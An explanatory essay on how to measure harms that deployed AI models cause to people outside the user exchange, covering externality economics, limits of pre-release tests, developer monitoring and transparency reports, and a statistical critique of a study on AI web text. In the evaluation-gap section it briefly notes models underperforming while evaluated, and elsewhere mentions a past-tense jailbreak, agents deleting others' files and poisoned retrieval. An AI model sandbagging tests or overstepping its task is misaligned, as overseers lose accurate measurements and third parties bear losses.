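# Measuring the Harm That Deployed AI Models Cause on the Wider Internet

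## What counts as a downstream harm and why pre-release tests miss it

A deployed AI model is one in real use, whether people reach it through a company's service or download its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and run it themselves. People use these models to write web pages, answer questions, make pictures and program computers. Much of the output is then used or seen elsewhere, as when a shop publishes the text, a programmer installs the software that the code calls for, or a stranger sees the picture. Downstream harm can arise at any of these later points, and it often affects someone who never used the model. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, and their reasons for worrying about it apply to AI with little change.

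### Costs outside the exchange

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the activity producing it. The British economist Arthur Pigou described externalities in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) without using the word. In his account, person A provides a paid service to person B and incidentally helps or harms other people, but A can't charge those who benefit or be made to compensate those who are harmed. One of his examples was factory smoke, which in large towns damaged buildings and vegetables and made households spend more on washing, cleaning and lighting.

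Suppose a factory spends £80 a day making goods that it sells for £100, and its smoke does £30 of damage to the neighbourhood. Owner and neighbours together are £10 worse off (ignoring any benefit to customers), but the owner makes £20, so the factory keeps running. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) describes the general pattern, in which private costs are lower than social costs and the market produces too much. Pigou's remedy was a tax equal to the harm. A £30 tax would turn the owner's gain into a £10 loss, so the owner would close the factory or, if a £15 filter removed the smoke, fit the filter and keep £5. A £3 tax would give the owner too little reason to do either, so the remedy depends on somebody having measured the harm.

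With an AI model, the developer is A and the user is B. They have an agreement, often with a price, and either can walk away. Everyone else is outside the exchange, including people who read the model's text, people who appear in its images, and owners of the websites it consulted. These positions depend on the particular exchange, so the same person can be a user in the morning, when they use a chatbot, and an outsider in the afternoon, when they read other people's AI text.

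Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, treat harm to third parties as a market failure. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Private bargaining, which Ronald Coase proposed in 1960 as an alternative to taxes, is unlikely to help much, because it works only when negotiation is cheap and the parties are well informed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a person wrongly profiled by a model is harmed and may never learn why.

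AI's harm to third parties is harder to measure when it comes from a model's outputs than when it comes from the computers, which would cause harm whatever the model wrote. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, begin their list of harms with electricity and water use, and cite a utility in Ohio that told residential customers to expect a $27 increase in their bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Meters record that consumption, even if separating AI's share is hard. No meter records false content from generative models, and Faivre and Cen describe the harm it causes as diffuse and hard to attribute to specific outputs, platforms or decisions.

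### Four routes from an acceptable answer to an outside loss

An output can satisfy any reviewer and still harm people other than the user, most obviously when many similar outputs accumulate. One AI-written page comparing vacuum cleaners does no damage, but forty thousand near-copies make it slower for everyone to find the page by someone who has tried the machines. If ten thousand people each lose three seconds, too little for any of them to report, the total is more than eight hours.

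*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) models this harm as congestion, equal to β ln(1 + ηD), where D is the volume of AI content, β scales the harm, and η sets how early it is felt. Each small addition to D adds harm at the rate βη/(1 + ηD), which shrinks as D grows but never reaches zero. Producers ignore this added harm when deciding whether to publish, and the volume rises sharply as the cost of making a page approaches zero. The logarithm is a modelling choice, so the formula is more useful for explaining the mechanism than for predicting the size of the harm.

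There is some evidence that web pages containing AI text are more alike than other pages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled newly archived English pages from August 2022 to May 2025. AI-generated or AI-assisted pages had an average similarity of meaning of 0.0701, 33% higher than the 0.0526 for the rest. Months with more AI text also had more similar pages overall (a correlation of 0.47, p = 0.004). The study found no significant link between AI text and factual errors (−0.19, p = 0.27), although about 75% of the US adults surveyed believed in one. It did not measure whether readers found less or learned less, so the similarity it found is at most a step towards a harm.

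Other harms occur only when someone misuses or reacts to a model's output. A model that helps with programming may recommend a software package that does not exist. An attacker can then publish malicious code under that name, and programmers who later get the same recommendation may install it. Users can also cause harm themselves, as when people had the chatbot Grok make sexualised images of real people. A picture of someone in swimwear may be harmless or abusive depending on whether that person agreed to it, which cannot be determined from the picture alone.

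Displacement happens even when the answer is correct and welcome. A reader who gets a recipe from an AI summary has no need to open the cook's website, so the site loses a visit and the advertising money from it. Many people see these summaries. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025) found, in one month of browsing data, that around six in ten respondents had visited a search page with an AI-generated summary.

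It is less clear whether the lost visit is a cost to society. Pigou called it a fallacy to add the losses of canal owners to the social cost of building railways, because customers gained from lower prices what the old producers lost. By that reasoning, a website's loss of readers to a better answer is not a social cost either. Faivre and Cen accept this point for jobs, saying that replacing labour is not itself an externality, though it may have wider effects, for example on public budgets. They see creators differently because AI systems learned from creators' work without paying for it, now compete with it, and may weaken the incentive to make more. A study of displacement therefore needs to measure both the visits lost and any later fall in the supply of original material.

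Finally, an AI agent, meaning a model that takes actions such as browsing or running code as well as writing answers, can cause a loss to outsiders even if nobody reads its output. An agent asked for the cheapest flight may open several thousand pages to give the user one correct line, and the travel sites pay for the traffic. An agent told to tidy a shared folder may delete a colleague's files. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds the example of an agent that acts on a poisoned retrieval, meaning material that someone has planted or altered to mislead it. The other party to a transaction may then bear the loss, despite having had no way to tell whether the agent was well governed.

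Downstream harm doesn't include harm to the user, such as when someone follows bad medical advice or comes to depend on a chatbot companion. The user is a party to the exchange, and the developer can examine the conversation. It also excludes failures visible in the output, such as a slur or a wrong sum, because a reviewer can mark them from the text alone. Some cases cross these boundaries. Bad advice to a parent can hurt a child, and a false statement becomes a problem for others once the user publishes it. In doubtful cases, it helps to ask who bears the loss and whether anyone could have detected the harm by reading the answer.

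Externalities can also be benefits. Pigou mentions a lamp at a private door that also lights the street, and Helbling mentions company research that adds to everyone's knowledge. Dolezal and colleagues suggest several possible benefits of AI text, including fluent writing by people who work in a second language and the translation of knowledge into languages that have little of it. If a second-language writer uses AI to write a repair guide, the external benefit goes to readers who can now follow it and would otherwise have given up. The writer's own gain is private because the writer is the user.

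A fair measurement includes both benefits and harms, but a count of AI-generated pages measures neither. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines AI-generated text as text that a language model generated or revised, so a clinic leaflet that a nurse wrote and a model polished counts the same as a page of filler.

### What a test before release can observe

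A pre-release test evaluates a model under controlled conditions before the developer releases it. Testers typically give the model a set of prompts or tasks and score the results. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform on such tests and how they behave in the world, and trace it to three weaknesses.

Many tests do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. A model can pass a multiple-choice exam by using shortcuts, and in some experiments models have underperformed while being evaluated. Scores also predict real behaviour poorly. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Testers also cannot anticipate everything.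 For example, researchers got past safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

Those weaknesses affect tests for any kind of harm, and better tests would reduce them. Externalities are harder to test for because the harm does not exist yet when the test takes place. The harm from one more vacuum-cleaner page depends on how many others are online. An invented package name is harmless until someone registers it, and a summary displaces a visit only if the reader would have made one. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, argue more generally that risks arise from real use and from the way systems interact with people and society. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) likewise says that early tests identify certain classes of failure but cannot fully anticipate behaviour in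 complex social and technical settings.

Some routes to harm are harder to test before release than others. Agents are probably the easiest, because a developer can build mock servers and shared folders and count the requests and deletions an agent makes, though the mock-up will include only the systems its builders thought of. Accumulation is probably the hardest, since a realistic test would need a copy of the web and its readers.

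Post-deployment monitoring is any measurement of a model or its effects after release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the aim as comparing real outcomes with the earlier risk analysis and spotting new risks. It reports that the practice is inconsistent and rarely standardised. There is a precedent in medicine. Stein and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration tracks the effects of drugs across the population after approval, and can add a warning label or, in the extreme case, take a product off the market.

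Stein and colleagues sort information about deployed AI into three kinds: where companies have built models into products, how people use those products, and what impacts and incidents follow. Usage logs, the developer's own records of what users asked and what the model did, help with the first two, but they cover hardly anyone outside the exchange. A log can show that a user requested 500 product descriptions, but not where the user posted them or who had to scroll past them. For open-weight models that people run on their own machines, the developer may have no log at all. Evidence about how AI use affects other people therefore has to come mostly from sources other than the developer.

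### How much exists, how much people meet, and what the model changed

Prevalence is the share of a population that has a given feature, such as the share of web pages containing AI-generated text. It depends heavily on the population chosen. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of a random sample of English-language pages from July 2026, but in over one-third of the sampled pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The first figure describes the whole stock of pages, while the second describes what people have been adding to it.

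Visokay and colleagues put the figure for August 2026 at about 24% of crawlable pages in all languages. Their estimate for English pages alone is higher, at 32.8%, so the inclusion of other languages does not explain the gap with Bestvater and colleagues. Both teams drew on the same public web archive and used the same main detector, the software that judges whether AI wrote a text. The difference must therefore come from how each team selected, classified and corrected its pages, which is a good reason to describe the method when quoting either number.

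Exposure is how often people encounter something, as opposed to how much of it exists. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by PageRank, which scores a site by how many important sites link to it. The score can be read as the share of time that a person clicking links at random would spend on the site. In August 2026, AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least-linked tier and 11.6% in the most central one. Across the whole period from 2019, the central tier held only 4.2% of pages but 30.2% of the PageRank weight. A random clicker should therefore encounter AI text on fewer than 24% of the pages they visit. Real people also arrive through search engines, apps and messages from friends, so PageRank is a less reliable measure of exposure than observing which pages they open.

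The counterfactual is what would have happened without the model. Suppose a recipe site had 1,000 visits a day before AI summaries appeared and has 700 now. If it would have fallen to 800 anyway, because a rival opened or interest in sourdough faded, the summaries reduced its traffic by 100 visits a day, not 300. The same caution applies to the similarity that Dolezal and colleagues measured, because we can't infer from a correlation across months what the web would have looked like if people had written all of it. Researchers can't observe the counterfactual directly, so they have to estimate it, and much of the disagreement about the size of AI's effects comes from how they do so.

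A researcher measuring one of these harms should first look at what developers already test and monitor, to avoid repeating it. The next step is to turn a general worry into an exact quantity, with a defined population, unit, period and comparison. That quantity determines where to observe, which in turn determines whose data the researcher needs. The researcher then draws a sample, identifies the AI output in it, corrects for the detector's mistakes and tests whether the model caused the change. Some harms are too rare or too sudden for a sample to catch, so someone also has to collect incidents and decide when to raise an alarm. Finally, the researcher compares the results with the pre-release tests and judges how reliable they are.

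## What AI developers test and monitor today

Developers observe their models in four main ways. They test a model before release, check conversations automatically while people use it, publish summaries of what people use it for, and report on accounts they have banned for misuse. All four focus on the model or its users, so they tend to miss what happens to an output after it leaves the developer's service. They are still useful for measuring harm to outsiders, because developers hold information that nobody else can collect.

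### Tests before release

A system card reports how a developer tested a model before release and what it found. These documents have become long. One is 319 pages, according to Mowshowitz's blog review of it, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

The cards from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, give a fair idea of what system cards contain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated September 1, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. Their successors followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the newer card, which has sections on biological threats, cybersecurity, harmlessness, the safety of agents, and a report by METR, an independent evaluator, about what the model can do.

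Many of these tests concern people outside the exchange, since most victims of a biological attack or a computer break-in would never have used the model that helped the attacker. But the tests measure only what the model can or will do. For malicious influence campaigns, which have a section in the November card, a test can show whether a model will write the posts but not how many people would believe them.

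Each observation covers one answer or one attempt at a task. Testers choose the tasks, and no outsider is present when the model performs them.

### How much failure a perfect score allows

Suppose testers give a model 1,000 prompts and it fails on none of them. If the true failure rate is p and the results are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.003, so at the usual 95% confidence level, the test can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. For n prompts without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

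On a service that handles 100 million exchanges a day (an assumed figure), a failure rate of at most 0.3% could mean anywhere from zero to 300,000 failures a day. To show with the same confidence that the service fails at most 100 times a day, or once in a million exchanges, testers would need to run about three million prompts without a single failure.

Even that calculation assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of real use, which they rarely are. Testers often pick prompts that are harder than the average request, which would make the real rate lower than the limit suggests. But people who set out to misuse a model keep trying new wordings until one works. Ecological validity, or how closely test conditions resemble real ones, therefore matters as much as the number of prompts.

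The calculation also counts only answers that a tester would mark as failures. A model that writes 1,000 competent vacuum-cleaner reviews gets a perfect score, but that score gives no upper bound on the harm caused by large numbers of acceptable answers.

### Monitoring conversations as they happen

After release, developers use classifiers, programs that score an exchange as acceptable or risky while it is in progress, so the service can block an answer or change how it responds. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity let the company offer Fable to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Such safeguards also catch harmless requests. With Fable 5, Mowshowitz found that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biological questions switched the user to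 another model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Monitoring live traffic can reveal uses that no tester thought of. But it examines single exchanges or the history of one account, so harm that builds up across many accounts is hard to notice. If 4,000 people each ask for ten vacuum-cleaner reviews, no single request or account looks unusual, yet the web may gain 40,000 pages. The developer could count such requests if it looked for them, but it could not count the resulting pages.

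How long developers keep records also limits what they can trace. Mowshowitz reports that people who wanted to use Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. If a developer deletes its records after a month and a harm surfaces after three, it can't trace the harm to the exchange that produced it. A site full of fake reviews could easily take longer than a month to attract readers.

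### Summaries of use and reports of misuse

Logs contain private conversations, so developers who publish findings from them do so in aggregate. Anthropic's tool Clio uses a language model to summarise each conversation, groups similar summaries, and describes each group without identifying details. Anthropic has since used the same approach to study AI's role in the economy, and OpenAI has used automatic classification to study what people do with ChatGPT. An analyst using these methods can learn, without reading anyone's request, that many people ask for marketing copy.

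*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes warnings from Clio's developers that the tool cannot definitively establish what a user intended, that its findings may not apply to AI systems with other users, and that chat data does not reveal the full effects of AI on society. The developers also described a trade-off between privacy and detail. A small group of unusual conversations is easier to trace to particular people than a large group. Clio's summaries are therefore probably least informative about rare uses, which may include some of the most harmful.

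Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports describing accounts they have banned for misuse such as fraud, hacking and covert propaganda. Each case involves a single account or a campaign run through several accounts. These reports come closest to covering harm outside the conversation with the model, because investigators sometimes trace a campaign to the websites and social media profiles where its output appeared.

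Developers' misuse reports cover only the cases that investigators found and chose to publish. If a developer bans 200 accounts one year and 400 the next, misuse may have doubled, or the investigators may have got better at finding it. A propagandist who switches to an open-weight model is no longer counted. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which reviewed more than 150 documents on 13 organisations, found that providers report child sexual abuse material that users generate or upload. The prevalence of other kinds of misuse remains unknown.

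| Instrument | What it sees | Unit of observation | Where its view stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-release tests in system cards | What a model can or will do on tasks that testers chose | One answer or one attempt at a task | At release, before anyone publishes or acts on an output |
| Automated monitoring of live use | Risky requests and answers on the developer's own service | One exchange or one account | At the edge of the service, and at harmless-looking requests that add up |
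| Privacy-preserving summaries | What people use a model for, in broad groups | One conversation, published as part of a group | At the user's intentions, rare uses and whatever happens to the output |
| Threat reports on banned accounts | Misuse that investigators found, sometimes with its traces elsewhere | One account or campaign | At undetected misuse, open-weight models and lawful use |

### The state of monitoring according to NIST

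NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, describes how people in the field see monitoring after release. It comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Center held three workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 specialists from federal agencies, another had 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and the last had 157 people in a range of roles. The report gives a total of over 250, although these figures add up to 216. The team also reviewed 87 papers.

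Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments and the excerpts from the papers into six categories of monitoring:

- Functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended.
- Operations: whether it provides consistent service.
- Human factors: how people and the system interact, and whether its outputs are transparent and of high quality.
- Security: where it is open to attack and misuse.
- Compliance: whether it follows laws, standards and guidelines.
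- Large-scale impacts: which of its properties have wide downstream effects.

The last category matters most for externalities, and Rao and colleagues list two gaps and a barrier under it. The first gap is a lack of metrics for benefits to people. Workshop attendees were still asking how to define impact, and how to notice that an AI system harms some groups more than others. The second gap is that harm spread over thousands of people is hard to capture in incident records when no single person could observe it. The barrier is open-weight models, which one attendee described as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

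Another attendee asked, "What externalities from use can be monitored effectively at [or] by the system?" The report can address only part of that question, because Rao and colleagues kept the work manageable by limiting it to an AI system and its "immediate interacting components". They left out societal indicators, wider economic trends and the spread of AI models. Even the large-scale category covers properties of the system, so a developer could satisfy the definition by measuring how readily its model writes fake reviews, without finding out whether any shopper read one.

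The limit is reasonable for a report on monitoring systems, but it means the 87 papers are not a survey of methods for measuring harm to outsiders. Attendees themselves mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easy to get. AI developers can get data most easily from their own logs.

### Who evaluates social impacts

If developers rarely look beyond their systems, outside researchers might do so instead. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examines how far they do, using 186 reports that developers issued when releasing models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. The study scored each source on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A source scored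 0 on a topic if it reported no evaluation, 1 if it mentioned one vaguely, 2 if it gave results with little explanation of method, and 3 if it gave results with enough detail to interpret them.

Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of that difference probably arises because the team found outside studies by searching for each topic, so nearly every study it found covered that topic, whereas a developer's release report scored zero for each topic it left out. The scores also measure how much detail a source gives, so a poor evaluation described in detail can still score well.

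Half of the release reports contained no evaluation of sensitive content, the best-covered topic. The share with no evaluation was 67% for bias, 83% for privacy and 92% for the treatment of data workers. The team also found no third-party evaluations of data work. Just over half of the third-party results concerned sensitive content, which anyone with access to a model can test. Working conditions and energy use are harder to study from outside because developers hold the necessary information.

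Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One said that evaluations tend to go ahead if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Sensitive content gets attention because an offensive answer can embarrass a company. Another interviewee said that the environment has become a touchy subject, so companies report nothing to avoid looking bad. This is consistent with the sharp fall in environmental coverage in release reports after the third quarter of 2023. Developers had reported their environmental impact before, so the difficulty of doing so can't fully explain the fall.

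Some of the reasons interviewees gave were practical, such as a shortage of research staff and of meaningful tests for most of the topics. Environmental impact was hard to calculate partly because some computing suppliers won't disclose even the postcode of a data centre. Ten interviews can't show how common each reason is, but they suggest that better methods would solve only part of the problem.

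For harm to outsiders, the study's more important limit is that it covered only properties of models that someone can assess without knowing how people will use them. It excluded a further level of the taxonomy it follows, for effects on people and society, including trust, inequality and the concentration of authority. The average of 2.64 is therefore no evidence that outside researchers adequately study those effects.

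### What companies disclose about impact

A company may measure more than it publishes. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose, with one point for each of 100 indicators. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave 13 companies an average score of 40.69. The 2024 average was 58, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because 55 of the indicators are new and only nine stayed the same. Some of the decline is real, though, because some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to disclose.

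On the 36 "downstream" indicators, companies averaged 17.8 points, about half the total, with a range from 7 to 33. This average may overstate how much companies know about their effects on the world, because some of the indicators cover rewards for people who report bugs, protection for whistleblowers and rules on acceptable use. A company can score on all of these without measuring any effect.

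Seven of the indicators are labeled "Impact". They cover which of the company's own products use the model, which outside products do, how many people use the company's products, how use divides between consumers and businesses, which businesses use the model most, what the largest government contracts are, and whether the company has published an assessment of benefits. None covers harm to people who don't use the model, so a company could earn all seven points without disclosing anything about visits lost by websites. Wan and colleagues explain that companies were asked for more direct disclosures in earlier editions, such as the market sectors affected, and are now asked instead who the users are and what they use.

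Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that the 13 companies share little or no information about the environmental or societal impact of their models. Partnership on AI is a little more positive. It finds that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, and that the leading organisations made moderate progress in 2025–2026 on sharing research into societal impact. But it also says that the prevalence of harms is still unknown.

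### The developers' case

Developers have reasonable grounds for not sharing their logs. Only the company that runs a service has its full logs, which include medical worries, legal trouble and business secrets. Rao and colleagues cite work showing that a company may not be able to share activity logs legally without users' consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent it. Removing names doesn't always protect users, because an incident report might contain exact times and details of what an agent did, and these can be enough to identify the user.

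Developers also know less about how their models are used than outsiders may assume. When another company builds a product on a model, the developer may learn how people use that product only if the other company monitors use and shares what it finds. In Partnership on AI's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, Tanjaya and Pratt write that model providers are well placed to collect and analyse information about impacts, but they list misaligned incentives and a lack of agreed standards among the obstacles. A company that publishes an unflattering number may look worse than competitors that publish none.

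Privacy is a much stronger argument against releasing conversations than against releasing totals. Partnership on AI concludes that companies hosting their own services can track how and why people use models without compromising privacy. A developer could publish the number of exchanges it handles each day, the share that ask for product reviews, and the number of outside web pages its agents open without identifying anyone. Data access laws may eventually require some of these figures, but companies could publish them now.

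Totals like these would make outside measurements much more useful. Suppose a travel site's server records show 5,000 page visits a day from one developer's agents. The site can work out what those visits cost it, but very little about the cost to websites in general. If the developer disclosed that its agents make 50 million page visits a day, a researcher would know that the site receives one in 10,000 of them, and could begin to work out how many other sites to study.

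## Turning a concern into a quantity that can be measured

A researcher would still have to decide what to measure even if developers published every total they hold. "AI is degrading the web" might mean that useful pages are harder to find, that more pages contain false statements, or that writers increasingly sound alike. Testing each claim requires different data, and one could be true while the others are false.

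### From a worry to a target quantity

The exact number that a study tries to estimate is its target quantity, which statisticians call the estimand. *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021) argues that researchers should define it in terms that "exist outside of any statistical model". For example, a study could target the extra time a shopper needs to find a first-hand review because of AI-written pages. "The correlation between AI text and search times" wouldn't meet this standard, because it names a method. Nobody can observe the extra time directly, so the researcher chooses an observable substitute, such as the change in search times since 2022, and states the assumption that makes the substitute valid. Here, the assumption is that nothing else changed search times much over that period.

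*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) offers a template for such definitions, in which one measures the amount of a concept in instances from a population. In one of its examples, a company wants to know how often its AI search engine gives stereotyped answers in typical use. If the company samples answers given to testers who were trying to provoke bad ones, it will greatly overestimate the rate.

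For harm to outsiders, the definition also needs to state who bears the loss, over what period, compared with what, and how large a change would matter. Each choice can change the result. The unit of counting also matters a great deal, since 40,000 near-identical vacuum-cleaner reviews on one site are 40,000 pages but only one website. It helps to decide how large a change would matter before seeing the data, because with a large enough sample, a delay of a tenth of a second would be statistically significant even though few shoppers would care.

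### Whether the number stands for the thing feared

Researchers can't directly observe some concepts, such as the range of ideas on the web, so they infer them from signs they can measure. Social scientists call such a concept a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement represents the construct.

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that AI researchers often jump from a vague concept straight to a measuring tool. They recommend writing an explicit definition first, partly because people without technical training can then object to it. In their example, a team counts phrases from a list of those that demean social groups, and people with disabilities might point out that the list omits calling them "inspirational".

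They also describe ways to check the finished measure. It should agree with other sound measures of the same construct (convergent validity) and should not simply track something else (discriminant validity). Both checks matter for the largest attempt so far to test public fears about AI text.

### Six beliefs and six signals

Dolezal and colleagues chose six common beliefs about AI text from online discussion and surveyed US adults about them, receiving 903 responses. The most widely held of the six, with 83.0% agreement, was that individual writing styles are giving way to a uniform voice.

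Dolezal and colleagues drew 33 monthly samples, covering August 2022 to May 2025, from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages. They aimed for 10,000 addresses a month and used the oldest archived copy of each, so that the samples would resemble newly published pages. A commercial detector, Pangram v3, classified each text as AI-generated, AI-assisted or human. By mid-2025, about 35% of new sites were AI-generated or AI-assisted. The lower figure of 24% from Visokay and colleagues covers old pages as well as new ones.

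The team turned each belief into a signal it could calculate every month, and correlated that signal with the month's AI score. A correlation of 1 or −1 means the two series have an exact linear relationship, and 0 means they have none. The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least that far from zero if there were no real relationship.

| Belief about AI text | Monthly signal | Correlation | p-value |
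| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The range of ideas is shrinking | Average similarity of meaning between pairs of pages | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| False information is more common | Share of checked claims that fact-checkers refuted | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Writing is artificially cheerful | Share of pages that a classifier labels positive | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| Articles link to fewer outside sources | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
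| Text is longer but has less content | How far a file-compression program can shrink the text | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| Individual styles are disappearing | Overlap in three-character sequences between pairs of pages | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Only similarity of meaning and positive sentiment were significantly associated with AI text. AI pages had an average positive sentiment score of 0.7042, compared with 0.3400 for other pages. But the sentiment classifier processed only the first 500 characters of each page and was trained on tweets. A positive tone also doesn't harm anyone by itself, so counting it as a harm requires further argument.

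Several signals are only loosely related to the belief they represent. The link count, as the team describes it, includes every link left after removing menus and footers, so it would include links to other pages on the same site. File compression works by finding repetition, and a page can be free of repetition and still have nothing to say. (The study also defines the compression ratio in two opposite ways, although with a correlation of −0.02 the direction hardly matters.)

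### Does similarity measure the range of ideas?

The similarity result is the study's best evidence that AI text narrows what people can find online. The team used a program called all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to turn each text into a list of 384 numbers, known as an embedding. Texts with related meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists and gives a value near 1 for texts that closely match and near 0 for unrelated ones.

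The average similarity between two pages is 33% higher for AI pages (0.0701) than for the rest (0.0526), but both averages are very low. In either group, two pages picked at random have about as much in common as a page on roof repair and a page on guitar lessons.

A small difference in topics could produce this gap. Suppose two pages on the same topic score 0.50 and any other pair scores 0.04. The average would be 0.0526 if about 2.7% of pairs shared a topic, and 0.0701 if about 6.5% did. So AI pages might be more alike because people use AI for a narrower range of topics, such as marketing, even if the ideas on each topic are just as varied.

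There is some evidence for this explanation. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared essays by people and by language models on the same topics. The average distance in meaning was almost identical, at 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models, but the distance in style was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models. Dolezal and colleagues found the reverse, a clear difference in meaning and no significant link for style. Essays aren't web pages, but I would expect a measure of ideas to still show a difference when the topics are the same. Three-character sequences may also be too crude to capture style.

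Text length can also affect similarity. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths. With one widely used program, average similarity rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150. Among programs designed to compare sentences, as MiniLM is, average similarity rose from 0.452 to 0.612 with one and stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with another. Liu and Shu did not test MiniLM, but even with the steadiest program they tested, average similarity varied by 0.026, more than the gap of 0.0175 between AI pages and the rest.

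They propose an easy check, which is to replace every text with a random one of the same length, from any period or group, and recalculate. In their own case, an earlier analysis had suggested that conservative Reddit comments became more alike after late 2022 while liberal ones changed much less. The random replacements reproduced 81% of that difference. Dolezal and colleagues could run the same check on the embeddings they already have.

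Similarity scores need a baseline too. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined a study that treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign that AI answers were converging. When two answers to the same prompt expressed different ideas, they still scored above 0.8 in 20% to 32% of cases. People may also disagree with the score. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) gives an example of two texts with high embedding similarity that human raters scored only 2 out of 5 for overall similarity. For web pages, a fair baseline would be human-written pages of similar length on the same topics.

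The 33% figure also applies only to pairs of AI pages, so it overstates the change in the web as a whole. If 35% of new pages are AI pages, only about 12% of random pairs will be two AI pages. The study gives no figure for pairs of one AI page and one human page. Assuming they are no more alike than human pairs, the average similarity of new pages would rise from 0.0526 to about 0.0547, or 4%.

Counting distinct claims would come closer to measuring what people fear. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) does this for model answers, and points out that a change of 0.2 in average cosine similarity has no practical interpretation beyond "more diverse" or "less diverse". If a hundred pages about descaling a kettle contained 40 different pieces of advice in 2022 and 25 in 2026, a reader could judge how much had been lost.

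### Two series that both rise

AI text became much more common over the 33 months, so anything else that rose steadily over the same period would correlate with it. For example, in *Population Size Predicts Lexical Diversity, but so Does the Mean Sea Level*, Koplenig and Müller-Spitzer (2016) found strong correlations between global sea level and the variety of words in books for six of the eight languages and national varieties they examined. They then simulated 10,000 series that drifted upwards but were otherwise random, and more than half had a correlation above 0.75 with sea level.

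By that standard, a correlation of 0.47 isn't remarkable. The usual p-value doesn't help, because it treats the months as independent even though each month's web is likely to resemble the previous month's.

Koplenig and Müller-Spitzer's remedy is to correlate changes instead of levels. When they compared year-to-year changes in sea level and vocabulary, the relationship disappeared. For web pages, researchers would test whether similarity rose most in the months when AI text rose most. This test is harder to pass, and it could miss an effect that builds up slowly. Even a positive result wouldn't establish that AI caused the rise in similarity.

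Trends unrelated to AI can hide a harm as well as create the appearance of one. If websites were becoming more accurate for other reasons, AI text could add errors while the overall error rate fell.

### Why "no significant link" is weak evidence of no harm

The study's most reassuring finding is the one on factual errors, but it is based on few checks. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, extracted up to five factual claims from each page. Fifty people recruited online then checked the claims from five pages each, with some overlap. They therefore covered at most 250 pages, or on average fewer than eight pages and fewer than 40 claims a month. If 5% of claims were false, a typical month would have about two refuted claims, but chance could easily make that none or four, and this noise pulls a correlation towards zero.

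The checkers spent an average of 41 minutes on up to 25 claims. They could mark each claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence, or subject to conflicting evidence. Only refuted claims counted as errors, so an invented statistic that nobody could trace would probably not count. Dolezal and colleagues describe how they measured agreement between checkers but report no score.

The survey question also differed from the fact-check in that it was about exposure (whether people were encountering false information more often) rather than prevalence.

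With only 33 months of data, a true correlation of 0.3 for any of the other signals would fail to reach significance about six times in ten, even if the months were independent. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation for style runs from roughly −0.11 to 0.54, which includes the 0.47 found for meaning. The data therefore can't show that AI text affects meaning more than style.

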